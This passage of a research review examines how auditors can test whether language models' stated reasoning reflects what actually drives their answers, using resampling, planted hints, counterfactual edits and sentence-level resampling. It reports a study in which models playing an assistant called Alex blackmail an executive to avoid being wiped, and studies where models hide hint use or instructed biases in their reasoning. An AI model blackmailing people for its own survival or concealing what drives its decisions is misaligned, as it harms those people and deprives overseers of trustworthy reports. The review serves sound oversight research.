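Disagreement depends only on how far p is from 50%. It falls when a cue moves p away from 50% and rises when a cue moves p closer. The cue in the last row has the largest effect in the table, reversing the model's usual answer, but the disagreement does not change.

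Comparing the two conditions reveals the effect in every row. Let q be the probability of the favoured answer with the cue. A cued sample and an uncued one disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average disagreement within the two conditions gives

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] / 2 = (q − p)²

This is 0.20 in the first two rows and 0.81 in the last, and it is zero only if the cue does not change the probabilities. An auditor needs repeated samples to estimate p and q, but the evidence of influence is the difference between them. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that this difference can exist even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

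Some evidence suggests that real cues often resemble the first row. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), models tended to switch to a suggested answer more often when they had been less certain of their own, and plausible suggestions swayed them more than implausible ones. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports more switching when the model's original answer was wrong. In *Check My Work?* (2025), models answering questions from a simulated student shifted probability towards whichever wrong answer the student mentioned. Disagreement starts out highest on questions where a model is unsure, so a cue can reduce it most there.

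The same arithmetic makes the mention rates harder to interpret. In the first row, a study with one run per condition will record a switch to the favoured answer in 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, of cases. Two runs without any cue would show the same switch in 25% of cases. More than half of the apparent effect is therefore due to chance, and an explanation need not mention the cue when the switch happened by chance. Running at temperature zero, as Young did, reduces this problem but may not remove it.

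METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) shows how large the problem can be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions, with no clue either time. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. An earlier Anthropic test, in which the clue gave the correct answer, would have counted such a change as use of the clue. Anthropic's later research corrects for random guessing spread evenly over the options. METR points out that this correction is too small when a model has ruled out two of the four options and is guessing between the others.

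METR's own solution was to adapt hard problems from mathematics competitions and existing test sets so that they had whole-number answers, which are hard to guess. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue. If the model then answered correctly with the clue, the answer almost certainly came from the clue. Resampling is useful here because it measures what the model does without the influence.

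### Whether more samples produce a mention

An explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make this objection to the hint tests. They add that if the omission comes from compression, some other sample should include the hint. To check, they drew 128 samples per question and kept the n samples that gave the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k mentions it is

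faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the score for the small model Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata, or when black squares marked the answers, the scores of all three models changed little with extra samples.

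Zaman and Srivastava treat the steady rise for the professor hint as evidence of incompleteness, and the contrast between hints as evidence against luck. Neither point is strong. The formula's value can never fall as k grows, so any hint the models occasionally mention will produce a rising curve. The hints may differ only in how often the models mention them. If each reply had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. At a 0.1% chance per reply, the probability would be under 2%, and the curve would look flat on a graph.

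The judge model was also unreliable, as they acknowledge. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their case for incompleteness rests partly on separate evidence. In one test, they took reasoning that never mentioned the hint and moved it to a prompt without the hint, and the reasoning still favoured the hinted answer.

If a model mentions the professor in 13% of its replies, two of its replies will differ on whether they mention the professor 23% of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). Replies from a model that never mentions the professor never differ in this way, so a measure of rationale disagreement gives the less informative model the better consistency score. A majority vote over the stated reasons would also discard the professor, the one influence that the researchers know to be real. It makes more sense to read the rare reasons and test each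 one by removing the influence it names from the prompt.

### Artificial cues and known causes

METR describes its clues as fairly artificial, and no real loan application contains a tag with the correct answer. METR also found that mention rates depended on how it presented a clue, so a rate measured on one set of clues may not apply to another.

Most planted hints are also very simple. A model can use "the answer is A" without working anything out or writing about it. METR made some hints harder, for example by hiding the answer in a calculation that the models could not do without written reasoning. In 21,272 responses to such hints, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed its working. The prompt told the models to use the hints, which may have made them more likely to mention them. Even so, the low mention rates for simple hints probably don't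 carry over to influences that take several steps to work out.

For a lender, though, the simple hints may be the better comparison, because a model needs no calculation to react to a name or a neighbourhood. METR itself warns that reasoning text may not reveal whether a model considered protected characteristics when reviewing a résumé.

One response to the charge of artificiality is to look for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) does this, and describes cases where a model took a blatantly illogical step without acknowledging it. The researchers tested whether models could recognise these steps by having them review their own work in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, flagged a step in all 13 of its confirmed cases. But it also wrongly flagged 40 other questions, out of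 69 in total, so the result is weak evidence of what the model recognised when it wrote the answer.

The main argument for artificial cues is that the experimenter knows what changed. Without a planted cause, researchers must infer the real one, and they may be wrong. METR adds that reading the reasoning is inherently least useful in situations where the truth is easy to establish. There is also some evidence that planted hints resemble the real problem. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on answers that hints had changed, and with some models these probes also detected unfaithful chains of thought in the expert-labelled collection. Probes trained on rationalizations that models were told to write did not.

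### Searching for influences that nobody planted

Turpin and colleagues also tested a more natural influence, social stereotypes. They wrote ambiguous stories about two people, then swapped the weak evidence between them. In one story, a White woman fidgets with her pockets, a Black man asks about prices, and the model must say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-3.5 chose the man because asking about prices suggested a purchase. When the details were swapped, it chose him again, now because fidgeting suggested a purchase. If stereotypes had played no part, half of such inconsistent pairs would have matched a stereotype. When the models reasoned before answering and were not told to avoid bias, the share was 59.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.5% for Claude.

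Someone still had to suspect race in advance, a step that *Biases in the Blind Spot* automates. A language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, it writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it. The model under test decides on both, and the system counts the pairs in which the decisions differ. If the differences are due to chance, the model should approve each version in about half of those pairs. The system reports a hidden influence if the model approves one version clearly more often and its reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the differing pairs.

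The researchers tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. Across 2,500 applications in the lending test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version but said creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Five of the seven models favoured female applicants for loans without citing gender.

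About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so some individual findings are uncertain. The generated versions can also differ in more than the intended attribute, although a check for such differences removed 42% of the proposed attributes. The system also cannot find an influence that the first model never proposes.

To measure how often the system misses hidden biases, the researchers again planted some, instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain attributes. In half of the 80 cases, they also told it not to mention this in its reasoning. The system found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, each with the correct direction, and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly.

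Plain resampling would almost never detect effects as small as the one for religion. If that effect raised an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 53.7%, the probability that two samples disagree would fall from 0.500 to 0.497.

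## Tests that change the input and check the explanation

If a model rejects an applicant and cites her debt, its explanation implies that an otherwise identical applicant with much less debt should have a better chance, and that changing only the address should make no difference. An auditor can submit both altered applications and compare the decisions with what the explanation implied.

Ordinary resampling keeps the input fixed, so it tests neither prediction. Planted hints change the input by adding a cue that doesn't belong in the case. Most of the tests below instead change the facts or the question itself. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure only self-consistency, but the tests do show which facts a decision depends on.

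A failed prediction about debt is not conclusive, because the applicant's credit history may also have been enough for a rejection. If changing the applicant's address reverses the decision, that is stronger evidence against an explanation that cites only debt.

### Searching for contradictions

Camburu and colleagues searched for inputs that would lead a model to contradict its own explanations. The model judged whether one sentence, the hypothesis, followed from another, the premise. The researchers created each contradictory explanation by rule, either deleting the word "not" or rephrasing the content in a form typical of a different answer, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". A second network then proposed a hypothesis that might lead the model to give that contradictory explanation.

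They counted a success only when the model produced the contradictory explanation word for word. In one case, the model wrote "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" for one hypothesis and "A man is a prisoner" for another about the same scene. A looser match would probably have raised their count of about 443 realistic contradictions. The researchers also searched for contradictions by hand, in three separate attempts, and found none. An auditor who reads a few explanations and sees no conflict therefore has little evidence that the model's explanations are consistent.

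### Inserted words that go unmentioned

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into an input until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted words. In one case the premise described a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered that the hypothesis might or might not be true, because "Not all men are tall". When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the model correctly switched to "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which didn't mention the colour.

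The researchers trained T5-base, a small early model, on three sets of questions with human explanations. For each test item, an editing model tried four insertions at each of four positions. For 23% to 46% of items, depending on the dataset and the training method, at least one insertion changed T5-base's answer but was not mentioned in its explanation. Adding random adjectives and adverbs to the search raised the highest figure to 59%.

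The test counts an item if just one of many attempts succeeds, so these figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful. If each of 16 insertions had an independent 5% chance of causing an unmentioned change, the test would count 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, of the items. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search would find more such items. They also note that an insertion might work indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence. An explanation that cites that part could then be accurate, although they expect such cases to be rare.

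Their other test turns the explanation into a new input. The model had explained one uncertain verdict with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers then gave the model "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, and it answered that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Its stated reason did not lead the model to its original answer. On the task of choosing which of two sentences defies common sense, 23% to 40% of explanations failed this way.

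An explanation can pass the insertion test by copying out the whole input, since it then mentions every inserted word. Siegel and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and proposed asking whether explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. They measured a word's influence by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion:

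TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over the possible answers x

For a decision to approve or reject, this is the change in the probability of rejection. A word that raises that probability from 1% to 49% scores 0.48, but the original test ignores this change because the most likely answer stays the same. The original test does count a change from 49% to 51%, which scores only 0.02, because the most likely answer changes.

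Siegel and colleagues then calculated the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of zero means that a mention carries no information about influence. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered before explaining:

| Task | Answer-changing words left out | Correlation of influence and mention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.41 |
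| Common-sense multiple choice | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Which sentence defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The multiple-choice explanations look best on omissions and worst on correlation. They tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

In their 2025 follow-up, Siegel and colleagues tested 62 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They replaced the probabilities with a yes-or-no record of whether the top answer changed, so the test also works on models that return only text. The simpler correlation accounted for 92% of the variation in the original one, while the rate of omissions accounted for only 6%. Larger models scored higher, but explanation length accounted for much of the difference in scores between models trained to follow instructions and models that imitated human explanations.

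To see the effect of length, suppose one inserted word in ten changes the answer. Short explanations mention 50% of the words that mattered and 10% of the others, while long explanations mention 90% and 50%. The long ones leave out far fewer influential words, yet the correlation between a word's influence and its mention is lower for them, at 0.24 against 0.35. Length can also mislead an auditor who resamples, because ten replies that each list every fact in the application agree perfectly without showing which facts mattered.

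Both studies used greedy decoding, and the later one did so explicitly to avoid spurious changes. But when a model reasons before answering, its answer probabilities depend on the one chain of thought it happened to write, so measuring the full influence of a changed fact would also require sampling the chain repeatedly.

### Predicting answers from an explanation

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers, usually with the help of its explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applies the idea to changed inputs. An observer reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predicts the answer to a related question, or declines if the explanation does not settle it. Precision measures how well these predictions match the model's actual answers, and generality measures how far the explanation extends to new inputs. An observer told "her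 debt exceeds 40% of her income" can predict decisions on thousands of applications, but can predict almost nothing from "her overall circumstances". A model that always gave the vaguer reason would still look perfectly consistent under resampling.

Some follow-up questions depend on beliefs that the explanation doesn't mention. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from that work, a model argues that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

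High precision can also come from easy questions that the observer would have got right without the explanation. Later studies therefore have the observer predict twice, once without the explanation and once with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did this with people and language models as observers.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict how three small open models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions about Wikipedia passages. Giving GPT-5-mini a model's chain of thought raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Giving it an explanation written after the answer raised the share by less than 5 points.

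Most of the benefit from the chains of thought seems to have come from information about the passage, so it doesn't show that they were much more faithful. Llama 3's chains added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama 3, and still added 18.2 on average when it was predicting the other two models. In one example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. That practically gives the observer the answer, whichever model it is predicting.

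### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A rejected applicant may care most about what would have got her approved. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested counterfactual explanations of this kind in seven open models. Each model answered a question, then rewrote it with the aim of changing its answer to a specified target. The researchers then gave the model the rewritten question and checked whether it produced the target.

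Success depended heavily on the task. For the sentiment of film reviews, six of the seven models hit the target at least 84% of the time. For hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, the rates ranged from 33% to 90%. For grade-school mathematics, they were between 0% and 13%.

The mathematics result may reflect poor arithmetic more than poor self-knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B had correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds, and the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer became 25. It changed one starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. The researchers had asked for final answers only, so the models could not write out their working.

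Success on mathematics rose sharply when the earlier conversation stayed in the context, from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small 24B. That conversation contains the target number, so the model may just have repeated it. A lender who tests a model's advice to an applicant should therefore submit the revised application in a fresh session.

Even when a rewrite gets the target answer, it does not identify the reason for the original answer. In the film reviews, the successful rewrites differed from the originals by 42% to 80% on average, by a standard measure of edits. If a model rewrites most of a rejected application and then approves it, the rewrite does not show which fact led to the rejection.

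### When a changed answer is only noise

Any comparison of two inputs can mistake chance for an effect. Suppose a model says yes 80% of the time to an original question and 80% of the time to a changed version. The change has no effect at all. If the auditor runs each version once, the answers will still differ with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

In 32% of such pairs, the auditor would see the answer flip and might blame the explanation for not mentioning the change.

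Repeated samples fix this by comparing rates of yes answers instead of single answers. With 50 samples of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.08

A difference of 5 percentage points could then easily be due to chance, but a fall from 80% to 50% is more than three standard errors and almost certainly real.

### The same answer to opposite questions

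*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes a test that reverses the question instead of planting a cue. If a model answers yes to "Is X bigger than Y?", it should answer no to "Is Y bigger than X?" The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs about films, books, places and historical figures. They chose fairly obscure subjects and filtered out ambiguous questions, and a blind check suggested that about 2% of the remaining pairs were ambiguous.

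Single samples would have been close to useless here. A model with no preference for yes or no that answered each question correctly 80% of the time would give the same answer to both questions in 32% of pairs. The researchers therefore sampled ten responses to each question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
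- On questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

Random errors tend to lower accuracy on both questions, while a preference for answering yes raises accuracy on one and lowers it on the other. These conditions identify this second pattern.

The models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, varied widely:

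| Model | Flagged pairs |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking budget | 0.04% |

The lowest rate amounts to two pairs. With ten samples, some pairs could be flagged by chance. If a model is right 80% of the time on both questions, a gap of 50 points or more turns up by luck in about 1% of pairs. To check, the researchers drew 100 responses to each flagged question from the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions. The rest were not necessarily all flukes, since a pair with a true gap of 45 points would also drop out. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed about the same at different temperatures (13.1% at 0.3, 13.7% at 0.7 and 12.7% at 1), whereas contradictions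 caused by random sampling should have become more common as the temperature rose.

Resampling only one question of a pair would have missed many of these cases. In a separate chat test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than a lesser-known film, *Puratchikkaaran*, and answered yes in all 25 runs. Asked the reverse, it answered yes in 23 of 25. The pairwise disagreement is zero for the first question and 0.15 for the second, so the answers to either question alone suggest that the model knows which film is later. The model always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 and placed the other film before or after it to suit the question.

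Resampling can still help if the auditor asks a better question. When the researchers turned on extended thinking and asked directly for *Puratchikkaaran*'s release date, five runs gave 2008, 1987, 1987, 2008–2009 and 2013, so the model was guessing. An auditor can detect such guessing by picking out the facts an explanation relies on and asking about each one separately, but this will not reveal the model's tendency to answer yes.

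Not every flagged pair proves rationalization. A new wording may lead the model to recall a different date, which it then uses and reports faithfully. This could explain many of the flagged pairs, since 52% of them in the median model contained inconsistent facts and no change of argument. It does not explain the 18% in the median model where the facts stay the same but the standard of comparison changes. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs and correctly compared their latitudes. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 runs, often arguing that the comparison makes no sense across continents.

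The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to predict, before the model had written any reasoning, how often it says yes to a given type of question. The best probe accounted for 67% of the variation between types. That figure is probably slightly too high, since they picked the probe from many candidates, but it suggests that much of the model's lean toward yes or no existed before it wrote any reasons. They do not claim that the lean caused the answers.

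### How much explanations improve prediction

Mayne and colleagues, who score explanations by how much they improve such predictions, used real records instead of invented edits. They drew 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff departures, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two records in a pair differed in at most two features. Eighteen models answered the original question and explained their answers. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, predicted each answer to the changed question, once without the explanation and once with it.

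If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which removed 9.55 of the 27.5 points of error, a gain of 34.7%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. It rose with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictions considerably worse.

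A positive gain is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears, because explanations from other models produced about nine-tenths of the same gain. This is partly because the predictors overestimated how often answers would change. When a model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Almost any sensible explanation might correct this error. Only the remaining tenth or so of the gain suggests that a model's explanation contains information specific to that model.

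Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. They list rates for ten models, including 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B. The larger models were mostly between 6% and 9%. On the income questions, highly misleading explanations were about 1.6 times as common when the person's education changed, while changes in race, sex or age made no difference. The researchers conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe complicated judgments and were not hiding social bias. The definition does not require the predictors to have been correct before reading the explanation, so the explanation did not necessarily cause their mistake.

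Each model gave only one output per input, so some failed predictions could be noise. Mayne and colleagues estimated ceilings on the gain (77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B) from repeated answers to the changed questions, but they did not resample the explanations. The ceilings imply that a predictor that always chose a model's most common answer would still be wrong about 6.4% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 2.6% for Gemma 3 27B.

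Those errors also affect the misleading cases, because even five perfect predictors would all be wrong whenever a model departs from its usual answer. Chance could therefore account for much of Qwen3-32B's 7.4% rate of misleading explanations, but less than half of Gemma 3 27B's 6.2%.

In an appendix on the Qwen 3 family, Mayne and colleagues attribute only 5% to 15% of unfaithfulness to inconsistent answers. They probably mean percentage points of prediction accuracy, which would fit the 6.4 points for Qwen3-32B. That figure is about a third of the model's shortfall from a perfect gain. Either way, the estimate covers only disagreement between answers. A model that always gave the same answer but a different reason each time would count as perfectly consistent, so the result does not show that rationale disagreement is a minor part of unfaithfulness.

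The models also rated their own confidence, which gives more direct evidence on whether uncertain answers come with poor explanations. Explanations improved prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when the model rated its confidence high, 10.2 when medium and 4.5 when low. We would expect this drop if uncertain answers came with worse explanations. But low-confidence answers may also vary more between runs, which makes them harder to predict however good the explanation is. The models chose "low" in only about 2% of cases, and the smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

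Mayne and colleagues add that a perfectly faithful model would report its uncertainty in its explanation, and that they never saw a model do so. To explain its decision completely, a model that rejects an applicant in eight runs out of ten would have to tell her that it could have accepted her.

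## Experiments that resample parts of the reasoning

Changing an application shows which facts a decision depends on, but not whether the sentences a model wrote about those facts affected the decision. Suppose a model rejects an applicant, and the third sentence of its reasoning is "Her debt is 52% of her income." To test that sentence, an auditor can keep the first two and have the model continue from there 100 times. If the model rejects the applicant just as often when the new third sentence is about something else, the original sentence made little difference.

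Regenerating the whole response gives weaker evidence than resampling from partway through. Full reruns might show that responses mentioning debt usually end in rejection, but an earlier remark could have led to both the mention and the rejection. When every continuation starts from the same two sentences, only random token sampling determines which ones mention debt next. This works like random assignment in a drug trial, so a systematic difference in the decisions must come from the new sentence and what follows from it.

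### The importance of a single sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned this idea into a measure. For each sentence Sᵢ, they sample 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that replace it with a new sentence Tᵢ. They set aside replacements that mean much the same as the original, as judged by an embedding model. Importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers:

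importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

Here A is the answer when the original sentence stays, A′ is the answer after a replacement, and ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. Suppose the model rejects the applicant in 90% of runs with the sentence about debt and in 60% of runs without it. The sentence's importance is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.31 nats.

Early answering, which makes the model stop reasoning and answer immediately, can rank the importance of sentences differently from resampling. Bogdan and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Calculations shifted the answer most under early answering, while sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more under resampling. A calculation changes what the model would answer immediately, but the model may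 be bound to do that calculation once it has chosen a plan.

The method is expensive. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so drawing 100 continuations at every sentence would take about 14,400 runs for one solution.

### Ideas that come back after removal

If a sentence about debt is removed from a model's reasoning, the model may bring up debt again two sentences later. *Thought Branches*, by largely the same group, therefore adds a measure called resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling an idea survives. The researchers resample from the sentence and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that point, and they continue until the idea no longer appears.

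They also define a stricter importance score, which uses only the continuations where the idea never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

This condition partly undoes the random assignment. Runs heading for rejection may be more likely to mention debt again, and the filter discards those runs. A larger share of the remaining runs would then end in approval, so mentioning debt would look important even if it had no effect.

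### Self-preservation and blackmail

The researchers applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's email. The emails show that the company will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Models playing Alex sometimes blackmail him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

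For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter score was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If half of the runs ended in blackmail, that would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate.

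Planning sentences scored higher. The researchers conclude that the decision to blackmail comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan, and that talk of survival is more like post hoc rationalization. However, the filter may explain part of the contrast. One of their planning sentences proposes an email threatening to expose the affair. A run that never proposes anything similar is very unlikely to end in blackmail, so such a sentence will almost certainly score high.

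The self-preservation scores are also smaller than the noise expected for individual sentences. Two batches of 100 runs from the same evenly split distribution differ by about 0.01 nats on average. Pooling many runs could explain the lower scores, but so could outcomes that hardly vary. If almost every continuation ended in blackmail, no self-preservation sentence could have scored much higher.

In a separate test that supports the finding, the researchers inserted self-preservation sentences into the reasoning, and the blackmail rate hardly changed. They still describe their result as a null finding, not as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation influences the models.

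### Moving reasoning away from its hint

*Thought Branches* also examines reasoning that was influenced by a hint but doesn't mention it. The researchers gave the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor supposedly favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they picked one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer but never mentioned the professor.

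They then added the first sentence of that text to a prompt without the hint and drew 100 continuations, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common in reasoning written with a hint.

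The researchers call this nudged reasoning. They think the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and that the text records real but skewed reasoning. The drop in "Wait" supports this view because it comes from comparing reasoning with and without the hint.

The gradual rise is weaker evidence, because any text chosen for ending in a particular answer should make that answer more likely as it goes on. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a small re-run on a personal website, shows this with two smaller models. It inserted the original hinted texts into their prompts, and also texts in which the 14-billion-parameter model had reached the correct answer without a hint. The table gives the share of runs that ended in the same answer as the inserted text.

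| Model continuing the text | Text moved into the prompt | Before | With the full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Hinted, wrong answer | 30% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Unhinted, correct answer | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted, wrong answer | 30% | 77% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unhinted, correct answer | 36% | 84% |

Correct reasoning swayed the models about as much as hinted reasoning did. Isolating the hint's contribution would require comparing hinted texts with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer. The re-run also showed that 47 entries in the source data covered only 38 different questions, so the original 40 may include repeats.

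The transplant also cannot distinguish reasoning that the hint nudged from skilful rationalization. If a model had settled on the hinted answer at once and then written a persuasive case for it, that case would still sway a model that read it without the hint.

### Résumés and the need for varied answers

The last experiment in *Thought Branches* is the closest to the loan case. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to interview the candidate. The résumé stayed the same except for the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. The researchers chose this model because its answers varied considerably, and they say their approach "hinges on variability". They kept eight prompts, on which the model said yes 46% of the time on average.

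The researchers generated 500 reasoning texts for each résumé and name variant, drew one new continuation from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. A group's effect is the average change in the chance of a yes after the model writes a sentence from that group. Sentences noting that the only question was whether to interview the candidate raised that chance by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered it by 5.9 points.

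Some effects are hard to interpret. The paper lists remarks that a candidate is overqualified among the common sentences that encourage a no, but "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the most favourable sentences for four of the eight résumés, adding 1.0 to 1.3 points. The score compares the chance of a yes just before and just after the sentence. If earlier remarks about seniority had already lowered that chance, a sentence with "maybe" could raise it slightly.

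The reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender, but the names affected which sentences appeared. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men tended to have more positive effects, though the correlation was modest (0.25). A regression attributed 77.5% of the names' effect to the sentences that appeared. That share may be too high if some groups of sentences contained conclusions such as "the answer is no", because the regression would attribute a name's effect to these conclusions however it arose.

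The experiment therefore shows that a sentence in the reasoning can affect the decision but omit the most important influence on it. For example, a candidate's name might make the model more likely to remark on languages, and that remark might then lower the candidate's chances.

If a model rejects an applicant in every run, the method gives each sentence of its reasoning a score of zero, whether or not the decision depends on that reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues limited their study to problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. A lender could use the method on borderline applications, but it would reveal little about a hidden bias that produces the same rejection every time.

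### From no effect to rationalization

A sentence can be true and still have no effect on the answer. In the résumé study, "Therefore, the answer is no" was an accurate report, and the model said no 99% of the time after writing it. But the sentence had almost no causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

A reason can also still affect the model's decision after it is deleted from the reasoning. Suppose an application lists debt at 52% of income and the model rejects it for that reason. Deleting the sentence about debt from the reasoning leaves the figure in the application, where the model can still use it. The blackmail experiment has the same limitation because the emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt. The threat to Alex could have led the model to blackmail whether or not it wrote about survival.

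An auditor can separate the role of the sentence from the role of the fact by testing both:

| Replacing the sentence about debt | Lowering the debt in the application | Likely interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes the decision | Changes the decision | Debt matters, and the written reasoning probably carries some of its effect |
| No change | Changes the decision | Debt matters, but the sentence only reports it |
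| Changes the decision | No change | The sentence steers the reasoning, but the size of the debt does not |
| No change | No change | Debt played no part, or another reason was also enough |

Redundant reasoning makes a null result even more ambiguous. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes tests that changed one step at a time, such as by deleting it or replacing it with filler. The vast majority of these changes had no meaningful effect, probably because the model could recover the answer from other steps. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tried seven kinds of disruption on mathematics, science and logic problems and found that reasoning models usually recovered. If a model replaces a missing argument about debt with one about credit history, the decision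 stays the same, even though debt may have settled it in the original run.

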